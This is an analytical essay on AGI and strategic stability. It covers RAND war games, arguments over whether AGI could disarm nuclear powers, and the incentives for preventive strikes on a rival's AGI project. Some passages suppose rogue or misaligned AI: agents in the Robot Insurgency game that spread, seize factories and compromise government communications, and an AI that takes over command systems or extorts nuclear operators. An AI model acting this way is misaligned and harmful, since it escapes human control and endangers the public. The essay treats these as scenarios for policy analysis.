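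The games also exposed gaps in what the government could do. Players in all four games wanted to shut down the infected machines without shutting down everything else, but they did not know which machines were vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off. Private companies own most of these systems, and foreign manufacturers built many of the robots. Private AI laboratories also have much of the expertise needed to analyse the agents. In one game, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks that officials would use to coordinate their response. Players also wanted to counterattack, with suggestions ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

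Two groups could not agree on what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defence. Others feared that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed for its recovery.

Some of this confusion probably has little to do with AI. Harding and Dickson's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* describes war games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which policymakers faced deadly cyberattacks. It concludes that policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. A rogue AI would add to a problem that officials haven't solved for human attackers.

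### A $200 billion race

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe a crisis that begins, without any attack, when American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it says represents AGI and asks for direct government support.

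Across six runs, the players' advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. They were more willing than other players to consider options that might speed up American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate American progress or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

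Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. A company's claim to have reached it might mean the government had a few weeks to act, or only that another product had done well on a test. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims for itself. They discussed what was holding American companies back, and often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Some saw a case for giving the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

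The players' advice was much less robust than Wohlstetter's. His team could assume four times as many Soviet bombs and still recommend the same bases, whereas changing one belief about AGI could reverse what the players recommended. Better evidence about first-mover advantage would therefore be very useful to a real Principals Committee. RAND can reasonably draw that conclusion from the games, even though they don't show which players were right.

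Other games in the series deal with biology, the economy and, in the Cyber Surprise scenario, sudden shocks in cyberspace. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than the existing safety net could handle.

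### What two hours of play can establish

The games are good for finding gaps. If experienced officials cannot say who has the authority to switch off a fleet of infected robots, that is a real gap, however unlikely the robot uprising is. The games also show how a belief leads to a recommendation, reasoning that people often leave out of policy papers.

The four Robot Insurgency games are weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places, while current or former principals filled seven. In one game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs, and the players knew that nobody would die if they got it wrong.

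The games also cannot supply probabilities. If four of six groups had recommended confronting China, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true proportion would run from about 22 to 96 percent, even assuming the groups were a random sample of possible cabinets. More games would narrow that range, but they would only measure how people respond to the scenario, not how likely it is to happen.

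Agreement between different games has the same limitation. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a separate game about the future of AI. Like RAND's players, they saw tension between companies and governments, and concluded that races were destabilising and cooperation was crucial. This makes it less likely that RAND's themes came only from its own scripts. But people who design games about AI races tend to read the same books, so the games may agree because they share assumptions.

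The biggest limitation of these games is that their designers have to invent the AI's behavior. In Robot Insurgency, the agents spread, seized factories and stayed silent because the designers had decided that they would. The players noticed the problem and asked for an analysis of the agents' psychology, which nobody could give them. Nobody could prepare to play a superintelligence the way a Soviet specialist could prepare to play the Soviet side in a Cold War game, by studying a long record of Soviet decisions.

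Lawson worries that people will treat a scenario as evidence of the threat. He argues that cybersecurity officials and companies have rehearsed catastrophes for 30 years, and that such stories often serve the organisations that tell them. He cites a 1996 RAND exercise in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. When the United States did go to war with Iran in 2026, he writes, cyberattacks were the least effective of Iran's responses. He mainly criticises the AI companies, which have begun to rehearse for the day after an AI catastrophe while lobbying Congress. But the danger applies to RAND as well, since people who spend an afternoon fighting rogue robots in a game may well leave thinking such robots more likely. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is worthwhile, so he objects mostly to how people use the games afterwards.

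### Known physics and unknown goals

Wohlstetter's team could do most of their calculations without knowing what Soviet leaders intended, because they were asking what a given number of bombs could do if the Soviets dropped them. They had blast data from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and later tests, and the remaining work was mostly geometry.

Suppose that a bomb wrecks every aircraft within a distance *R* of where it explodes. Half of all bombs land within a distance *C* of the aiming point, a measure of accuracy called the circular error probable. If the errors scatter evenly in all directions, the probability of destroying an aircraft at the aiming point is:

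*P* = 1 − 2^(−*R*²/*C*²)

The basing study considered a 40-kiloton bomb with a *C* of 4,000 feet. If *R* were 6,000 feet, a figure chosen only for illustration, *P* would be about 0.79. Blast radius grows with the cube root of a bomb's yield, so a 100-kiloton bomb would have an *R* of about 8,100 feet and a *P* of about 0.94. An analyst who is unsure of the yield or the accuracy can try several values and see how much *P* changes.

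There is no comparable formula for AGI. Developers can measure how a model performs on a test, but they cannot work out from the size of a training run what goals the finished system will have or what it will be able to do to people trying to stop it. Planners who don't know an enemy's goals can often prepare for everything the enemy is capable of. That does not work well for AGI, because its capabilities are also unknown.

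RAND's reply, in Girven's words, is that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures against disaster that would be worth taking whatever course AGI follows. The players in Robot Insurgency also looked for such measures. They called protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres a "no-regret" response, since it would help no matter who had attacked.

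An example with invented numbers shows how much this can achieve. Suppose that a government has time for only one response, and that the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100, would be as follows:

| Response | If China attacked | If a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
| Work with China to lock down networks | 100 | 20 |
| Protect infrastructure and isolate data centres | 40 | 40 |

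Let *p* be the probability that China did it. Mobilising has an expected loss of 20*p* + 100(1 − *p*), which is below the 40 for protecting infrastructure only if *p* is above 0.75. Working with China is better than protecting infrastructure only if *p* is below 0.25. Between those values, protecting infrastructure is best, so officials don't need to know *p* precisely. This is an advantage in the first hours of a crisis, and the strongest argument for RAND's approach.

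But the 40 in the last column is a prediction about AI. If the agents could break into protected systems, the loss there might be 95, and protecting infrastructure would not be the best choice for any value of *p*. Looking for robust options reduces the need to predict who will attack, but it still requires some idea of what the attacker can do.

Wohlstetter's own work shows how quickly such an idea can go out of date. His team had tested their bases against different numbers of bombs, but only bombs carried by aircraft that radar could detect. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, examined the intercontinental missile, which would arrive with essentially no warning. They found that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against such missiles, and they started looking for new defences.

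Smith and colleagues plan to revise their work in a similar way. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, they may let the players trace the attack quickly or give them better-protected infrastructure, to see which changes help. They could also vary the AI agents, making them fail against basic precautions in one run and anticipate the government's plan in another. A response that worked in both runs would deserve more confidence than one that worked only against the originally scripted agents.

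## Would AGI end nuclear deterrence?

If a country could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack by a rival with AGI, it would be safe from conquest even if it lost the race to build AGI. Losing would still be a serious setback, but its leaders would have much less reason to panic, race recklessly, or attack a rival's AGI project.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that whether nuclear deterrence survives AGI matters more than who wins the race to build it. If deterrence holds and the United States loses the race, they expect that it could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. It probably could not deter Chinese expansion in the South China Sea by threatening nuclear war, because nobody would believe that Americans cared enough to carry out the threat. If deterrence fails, they think everyone is in danger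 regardless of who is ahead.

Some models of the AGI race assume that deterrence will fail. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first state with an obedient AGI will dominate all the others, which will have no way to retaliate. In its model of a nuclear standoff, players need a bigger prize to strike first when war would be more destructive, but in its model of the AGI race, the size of the possible disaster has no effect on when a player deploys AGI. This result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody has a second strike.

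### How AGI could disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the claim in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Goldstein and Salib report that he expected superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, had already warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and the analysis of huge datasets might expose mobile missiles and submarines.

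Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that a state could defeat a second strike in three ways. It could destroy all of its enemy's weapons, cut the links between the enemy's leaders and their forces, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, since radar barely penetrates seawater and the ocean is vast and noisy. A navy with AGI might combine sonar with sensors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and with satellite radar that picks up faint wakes. As a partial precedent, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, when they were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Russia and China carry some of their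 land-based missiles on trucks. AI could search satellite images for the trucks much faster than human analysts can, and an attacker could then bombard the small areas where they might be.

Winter-Levy suggests that even a cyberattack that only delayed the enemy's command system might give the attacker time to track down more of the weapons. Missile defence would then have to stop the surviving weapons. It must track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys, and hit them within about half an hour. AI might get better at recognising decoys and help design lighter interceptors.

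Recent versions of the argument rely less on breakthrough weapons and more on cost. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. A country with a lead in AI could then afford the hardware for a disarming strike, while weaker countries might struggle to build countermeasures in time.

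*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a Substack essay by pimpale, gives the most detailed plan. The attack comes without warning in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are in their garrisons, bombers are at their airfields, and most submarines are in port, so the attacker has to find only a handful of submarines at sea. The attacker's own submarines launch missiles from near the enemy's coast. These arrive in under ten minutes, while the enemy's leaders need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a counterstrike. Thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit shoot down whatever the enemy still manages to launch. The essay estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare.

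This plan is more troubling than Aschenbrenner's because it does not need superintelligence or new physics. Most of the technology exists, but it is too expensive or too slow to build in the necessary numbers.

### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, gives the fullest argument that deterrence would survive, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. His use of "AGI" includes superintelligence. He begins with Schelling's observation that a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To change that, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed every enemy nuclear weapon or a defence that stopped nearly all of them.

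A disarming strike would require thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people to work as planned at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. A national air traffic system is also complicated, but engineers can watch it run every day and fix what goes wrong. AGI could simulate the strike, but the simulation would depend on guesses about the enemy's forces. Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether the simulation's forecast was accurate or badly misleading.

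Some arithmetic shows how demanding the task is. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 targets, with a 99 percent chance of success against each, and that the outcomes are independent. The probability of destroying them all is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

So there is a 63 percent chance that at least one target survives. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying every target, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. A single failure could be disastrous because, according to Winter-Levy, one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

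Real failures would not be independent. If the same software guided every part of the attack, the parts would tend to succeed or fail together. That raises the odds of complete success, but also the odds that a large part of the enemy's arsenal survives. Planners would also have to know that the figure was 99 percent and not 95, and Fearon thinks they could never establish that.

The defender can also make each target harder to destroy, and decoys are a cheap way to do it. Suppose the attacker got its 99 percent by firing four warheads at each target, with each warhead's success independent of the others. If the defender adds 100 convincing decoys, the attacker has only two warheads per target. Its chance of destroying any particular real target falls to 90 percent, and its chance of destroying all 100 falls to about 1 in 38,000.

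Randomisation defeats prediction in a different way. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in a private room, an AGI can't know the result until the order goes out, however clever it is. Missiles that change course at random are unpredictable for the same reason.

Fearon recommends stricter air-gapping (keeping systems physically disconnected from outside networks) to guard against cyberattacks. Crews could also use random code tables printed on paper. He adds that an attack would usually disable a command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Even the loss of the whole government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed.

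If missile defence somehow became perfect, a state could deliver its bombs by other means. Fearon suggests smuggling small devices into the enemy's country, as traffickers do with drugs, or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defence. In case missile submarines can no longer hide in the oceans, one of Fearon's colleagues proposes putting them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

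Fearon then argues that wealth and better conventional weapons would not make up for the lack of a disarming strike. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the result depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on how strong it is. North Korea has a tiny economy, but Kim Jong Un cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. If AGI doubled the American economy, it would do little to change this.

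Nuclear deterrence protects a country's vital interests better than its marginal ones. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize disputed territory, and Goldstein and Salib think an AGI superpower might start more proxy wars because it would expect to win them. So the first state to build AGI could gain a lot even if it couldn't conquer its main rivals.

### Could a computer find every weapon?

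Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that nobody could build a computer powerful enough to guarantee the complete picture of an enemy's forces that a disarming strike needs. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons.

First, the data may be wrong. Sensors fail and enemies plant false information, so the computer needs a theory of which data to ignore. It can't get a trustworthy theory from the same doubtful data.

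Geist's other reason is that combining reports from many sensors into one picture, known as sensor fusion, can become harder much faster than the amount of data grows. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks, then photographs them again after they have moved. There are 20 × 19 × … × 1, or about 2.4 quintillion, ways to match the trucks in the two pictures. A third picture squares that number. With two pictures, a computer can quickly find the most likely match without trying every possibility, but no known method is fast in every case with three or more. Faster computers help little with problems like this. If each extra truck doubled the work, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more trucks.

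Lin points out that this argument is limited to the worst cases, and most real situations may be easier. Lin also notes that computers can often find an approximate answer when they can't find the best one.

Neither limit helps an attacker as much as it would help a delivery company, because the defender is deliberately trying to create the worst cases, and an approximate answer that located 95 of 100 launchers would leave five able to retaliate. Geist's argument is weaker for a surprise attack in peacetime, because an attacker doesn't have to solve the fusion problem to find a launcher parked in a known garrison. Winter-Levy broadly agrees with Geist about deterrence but says he might not go so far as to call the problems intractable.

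Geist and Alvin Moon, who also worked on RAND's extinction study, widened the argument in a 2025 working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. They discuss limits that physics and computational complexity would impose on any AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists similar ones, including the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation requires. These absolute limits are too high to stop a computer from tracking a few hundred trucks. *From AGI to ASI* also lists two limits that matter more here: an AI cannot know what nobody has measured, and building things takes time.

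AI may also help the side that is hiding. A review in Insight Turkey describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine faked images, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy's sensors. Lin notes that the defender has an advantage because it can test its tricks against its own forces, while the attacker has to guess how those forces will behave.

Even an attacker that found every target would still have to hit them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that a mobile launcher can move while its position is being sent to the forces that will strike it. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be 13 kilometres away after 20 minutes. The attacker would need to track the launcher continuously and redirect missiles in flight.

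### Would destroying most of the weapons be enough?

Fearon's argument is most persuasive if an attacker needs complete success. Winter-Levy explains that nuclear specialists disagree about whether it does. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would hardly matter, because the damage would still be terrible if the other 10 percent got through. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

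Missile defence makes damage limitation more plausible. If each of the 100 targets in the earlier example holds one warhead, and interceptors stop 90 percent of the warheads that survive the first strike, each target has only a 0.1 percent chance of landing a warhead on the attacker. The probability that none gets through rises from 37 percent to 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. An attacker therefore doesn't need a perfect first strike or a perfect defence if the two are good enough together. Fearon treats them mostly as separate problems, which is the weakest part of his case.

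But the improvement depends on how many warheads each survivor carries. If a submarine with 100 warheads escaped, the same defence would let about ten through. Present defences are also far less than 90 percent effective. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of success, according to pimpale. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's. If AI made the hardware ten times cheaper, the cost might fall to $350 billion, which the United States could afford. But Russia's decoys would become cheaper too if it had similar AI.

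A leader would still have to order the attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Lalwani asks whether a president today would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese weapon. A leader who was secure and not at war seems unlikely to risk several cities on an untested plan, even one with a 90 percent chance of success.

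However, the ability to limit damage could matter even without an attack. In Fearon's auction, a government that expects to lose two cities can bid higher than one that expects to lose 20. A state that leads in AGI might therefore gain leverage in a crisis long before it could disarm its rival with a first strike. This makes Fearon's conclusion that AGI would provide little leverage over nuclear states less secure than his conclusion that it would not enable conquest.

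### How quickly defenders can respond

Fearon expects states to restore their ability to retaliate whenever technology threatens it. They have done so before, but some countermeasures are very slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the new American missile submarines, the Columbia class. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. A country that ordered new submarines after noticing a rival's breakthrough would get them long after the two to five years that pimpale estimates.

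Other countermeasures take much less time. A government can put more submarines to sea, drive its mobile launchers out of their garrisons, hang netting over roads, and build decoys. Some of these would take only days, and none requires AGI. They are especially effective against a surprise attack in peacetime, since such an attack relies on the enemy leaving most of its weapons in known places.

Much therefore depends on whether the defender notices the danger. Covering the ocean with sensors or putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit would be hard to hide, although pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbital weapons as a data centre in space. Winter-Levy worries more about software. If AI suddenly got much better at analysing data that a state already collected, its rivals might see no change and could be vulnerable for months without knowing it. The danger would be greater if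 AI were improving very quickly.

A disarming strike could still plausibly become possible if one country held a large lead in AI for several years and its rival failed to notice or respond. This is a much narrower claim than the idea that whoever builds AGI first will rule the world. A lead of a few months would probably not be enough, because satellites and interceptors take time to build even if AI designs them.

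The countermeasures have dangers of their own. Goldstein and Salib expect that frightened governments might give more people the authority to launch, or build "dead hand" systems that retaliate automatically. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter, though specialists disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. A weak state might even threaten to detonate its whole stockpile at home and cause a nuclear winter, a threat that resembles the Doomsday Machine Kahn rejected. Fearon acknowledges that restoring a second-strike capability could be dangerous as well as expensive. Deterrence might therefore survive AGI while accidental nuclear war became more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch in a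 crisis.

### The capabilities that Fearon sets aside

Fearon complains that some discussions of AGI are like Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, there is always another threat and no policy can help. In an imaginary exchange, he answers the threat of hacking with air gaps. When the AGI responds by brainwashing or extorting the people who run the nuclear forces, he admits he is not sure what anyone could do, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

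This is a reasonable way to plan, since a government can't prepare for omnipotence. But it doesn't show that the capabilities are impossible, and there is a wide range of abilities between hacking and mind control. John Walker's spy ring sold US Navy cipher keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years, and the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges on an air-gapped network. An AGI that could recruit a dozen people like Walker, or imitate a commander's voice, would be much more dangerous than the hacker in Fearon's first exchange, and he says little about that case. It would still have to deal with every submarine, so his broader argument holds, but less certainly than he claims. For most of the chapter he argues that AGI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, but he concludes flatly that it will not.

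His argument also assumes that the attacker is a state with cities it does not want to lose. Mitre and Predd's list of security problems included artificial entities that act on their own to threaten people, and Fearon writes that he has no "considered views" on those. Secure submarines can deter the United States or China, but they may not deter a misaligned AI that has no cities to lose. An AI that had already taken over a country's command systems from within would not need to find that country's submarines.

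## When would a state strike a rival's AGI project?

A government that sees a rival approaching AGI can't be sure nuclear deterrence will survive, even if it would, and may be tempted to attack the project while there is still time. RAND's Cold War analysts studied when a frightened government would strike first, but they were thinking of a rival whose missiles might already be on their way. An unfinished AGI project poses no such immediate threat, so the reasons for striking it are closer to Israel's reasons for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

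### How fear feeds on itself

Schelling opened *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar has a reason to fire first if he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or if he thinks the householder expects him to shoot.

Two people who were both certain that neither wanted to shoot would have nothing to fear, but uncertainty about the other side is enough to start the process. Suppose two governments don't know what kind of leader they each face. On each side, 10 percent of the possible leaders would attack no matter what. Another 10 percent would attack if they thought the chance of being attacked was above 5 percent, a further 20 percent if they thought it was above 15 percent, and a further 30 percent if they thought it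 was above 35 percent. The rest would never strike first.

If only one leader in ten wants a war, each government starts by seeing a 10 percent chance of attack. Some leaders would strike first out of fear once that chance passed 5 percent, so the chance rises to 20 percent. That exceeds the limit of leaders who would strike at 15 percent, which raises the chance to 40 percent, and the next group's fear raises it to 70 percent. If better-protected forces had raised the limits of all the leaders who didn't want a war above 10 percent, the chance of attack would have stayed at 10 percent.

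### Kent and Thaler's index

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, and his colleague David Thaler developed a way to measure this danger. In RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), they defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first. For each side, they compared *F*, the cost of a war in which it strikes first, with *W*, the cost of a war in which it waits and the enemy strikes first. Their index multiplies the two sides' ratios:

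Index = (*F*/*W* for the United States) × (*F*/*W* for the Soviet Union)

An index near 1 means that neither side gains much by going first. Each side's ratio is also its threshold for attacking, as in the example of the bombers on open runways. If a country would lose 60 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, striking is the better choice once its leaders put the chance of an enemy attack above 60 percent. If both sides then move their missiles to submarines, heavier retaliation might raise the loss from striking first to 95 and the threshold to 95 percent. If the two countries are alike, the index rises from 0.36 to about 0.90.

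Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time, but they warned that simply cutting the number of weapons could make matters worse, because the type of weapon and where it was based mattered more. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. An attacker that fired everything would destroy only half of the other side's missiles. If a treaty then left each side with 50 missiles carrying ten warheads each, the number of warheads would halve, but either side could destroy all of the other's missiles with ten of its own.

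Missile defences can have a similar effect. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that a nationwide defence on either side would generally erode stability. A defence too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so the side that struck first would suffer less retaliation.

The index assumes that leaders compare costs. Another RAND analyst, Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, thought leaders in a crisis would respond less to incentives than to a feeling that they had no choice. A government that had convinced itself war was coming anyway could therefore strike even when the index was high.

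### From preemption to prevention

Chinese leaders might want to bomb an American AGI project if they expected its success to leave China permanently weaker, even if they were certain that the United States had no plans to attack them. This would be a preventive attack. The Kent-Thaler index does not cover this danger because it measures the temptation to strike first when a war may be about to start.

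Analysts now discuss such attacks openly. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes recommends that American policymakers hold an exercise on when and how they would act against a Chinese AGI project. His options range from diplomacy and espionage to military strikes on data centres, possibly before China has AGI, although he calls strikes the most dangerous option. Some coverage, including Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), made the exercise sound more like a call to attack. But the idea also alarmed people who understood it. In 华侨网's *鲁莽至极* (2026), a Chinese-language article, the arms analyst William Hartung called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might or might not use them in future.

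A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows what the decision depends on. Let *d* be the probability that the rival's project will give it dominance, *s* the probability that a strike will stop the project, *L* the loss from living under the rival's dominance, and *C* the cost of striking, including retaliation. Striking is worthwhile if:

*d* × *s* × *L* > *C*

With a loss of 100, a cost of 20 and a 50 percent chance of success, striking is worthwhile when *d* is above 40 percent. If the chance of success is only 20 percent, striking is never worthwhile, because even if dominance were certain, the expected benefit would be 20, no more than the cost. The table gives the threshold for *d* in these and other cases.

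| Chance that the strike works | Threshold if striking costs 20 | Threshold if striking costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 25 percent | 62.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 40 percent | never worthwhile |
| 20 percent | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

Between nuclear powers, the expected harm to the attacker from a strike could easily be 50 or more, on a scale where losing the race is 100. If a nuclear war would be ten times as bad as losing the race, a 3 percent chance of causing one adds 30 to that harm. That is enough to move a government from the middle column to the last one.

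The loss from a rival's dominance depends on whether AGI would permit a disarming strike. If a country's submarines would still protect it from conquest, losing the race might mean a loss of 30 instead of 100. A strike that itself caused a loss of 20 and had a 50 percent chance of success would then never be worthwhile. Stokes's own report argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which gives leaders another reason to expect a smaller loss. It also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI if China gets there first. Theft would be dangerous, but probably much safer than bombing.

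A strike might well fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst criticising MAIM, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. These are serious problems, but an attacker would not need the near-perfect success that a disarming nuclear strike requires. Destroying half of a rival's advanced chips might delay its project by many months. The delay would help only if the attacker caught up or negotiated an agreement in that time.

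Bombing is also only one option. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists data centres, chip foundries, power supplies, the models themselves and even researchers as possible targets. The attacker might use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins. Suppose an act of sabotage has only a 10 percent chance of stopping a project, but the attacker expects to escape blame and puts its own losses at 2. Sabotage is then worthwhile once *d* is above 20 percent, half the threshold for the strike with losses of 20 and an even chance of success. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide probably do less damage. But he warns that a small war can turn into a big one, so a state could start a major war with an attack from which it expected to lose little.

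The state that is behind has the more obvious motive to strike. It might even welcome retaliation in kind, since it would lose a less valuable project than its rival did, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. But a state that already had AGI might also attack to preserve its advantage while others were catching up, so the danger wouldn't necessarily end once one state reached AGI.

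### What leaders would have to believe

Nobody can measure the four quantities in the calculation, so a decision to strike would depend on what leaders believed about them. Mueller argues that these beliefs matter more for stability than how close anyone actually is to AGI or what AGI can do. The players in RAND's Two Moonshots games received the same briefing but gave opposite advice, mainly because they disagreed about how much the first country to reach AGI would gain.

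*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war over AGI. Discussing a later version of this RAND study, the newsletter Import AI argued that if the danger is greatest when leaders believe in powerful AI, explaining it to them may make an attack more likely. The newsletter also thought that keeping leaders ignorant seems irresponsible, and it saw no obvious answer.

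Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI will do for it. He admits that the American government has little influence over how AGI is described compared with companies, which have strong reasons to promise investors a revolution. When a chief executive tells shareholders that the first company to build AGI will own the future, the Chinese government hears it too.

For now, these analysts mostly expect leaders to hold back. Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak titled their July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Mueller points out that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect China to put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. Two other contributors to the collection, Jane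 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and a brief lead of uncertain size would be a poor reason for a war.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, agree that there are reasons to doubt that a state would strike. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and tend to dismiss it as science fiction. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think this restraint could fail. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, even if nobody planned to attack a data centre, because Taiwan makes much of the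 world's supply of advanced chips.

The first of these reasons for restraint, scepticism about superintelligence, is the least dependable, because it could disappear within weeks if a rival's system did something astonishing. Leaders who had never taken the subject seriously would then have to decide quickly whether to strike, probably without a plan. For this reason, Stokes's proposed exercise makes some sense even to someone who thinks a strike would almost always be a mistake. The players might well discover that they had no good options, which would be useful to know before a real crisis.

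### Would faster progress make an attack less likely?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals are capable of. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in datasets, code and private computing clusters. She concludes that moving quickly, and openly enough for rivals to follow one another's progress, might be safer than a long period of uncertainty. Once governments had AGI, they could use it to simulate crises and might learn, for instance, that a rival would misread a blockade.

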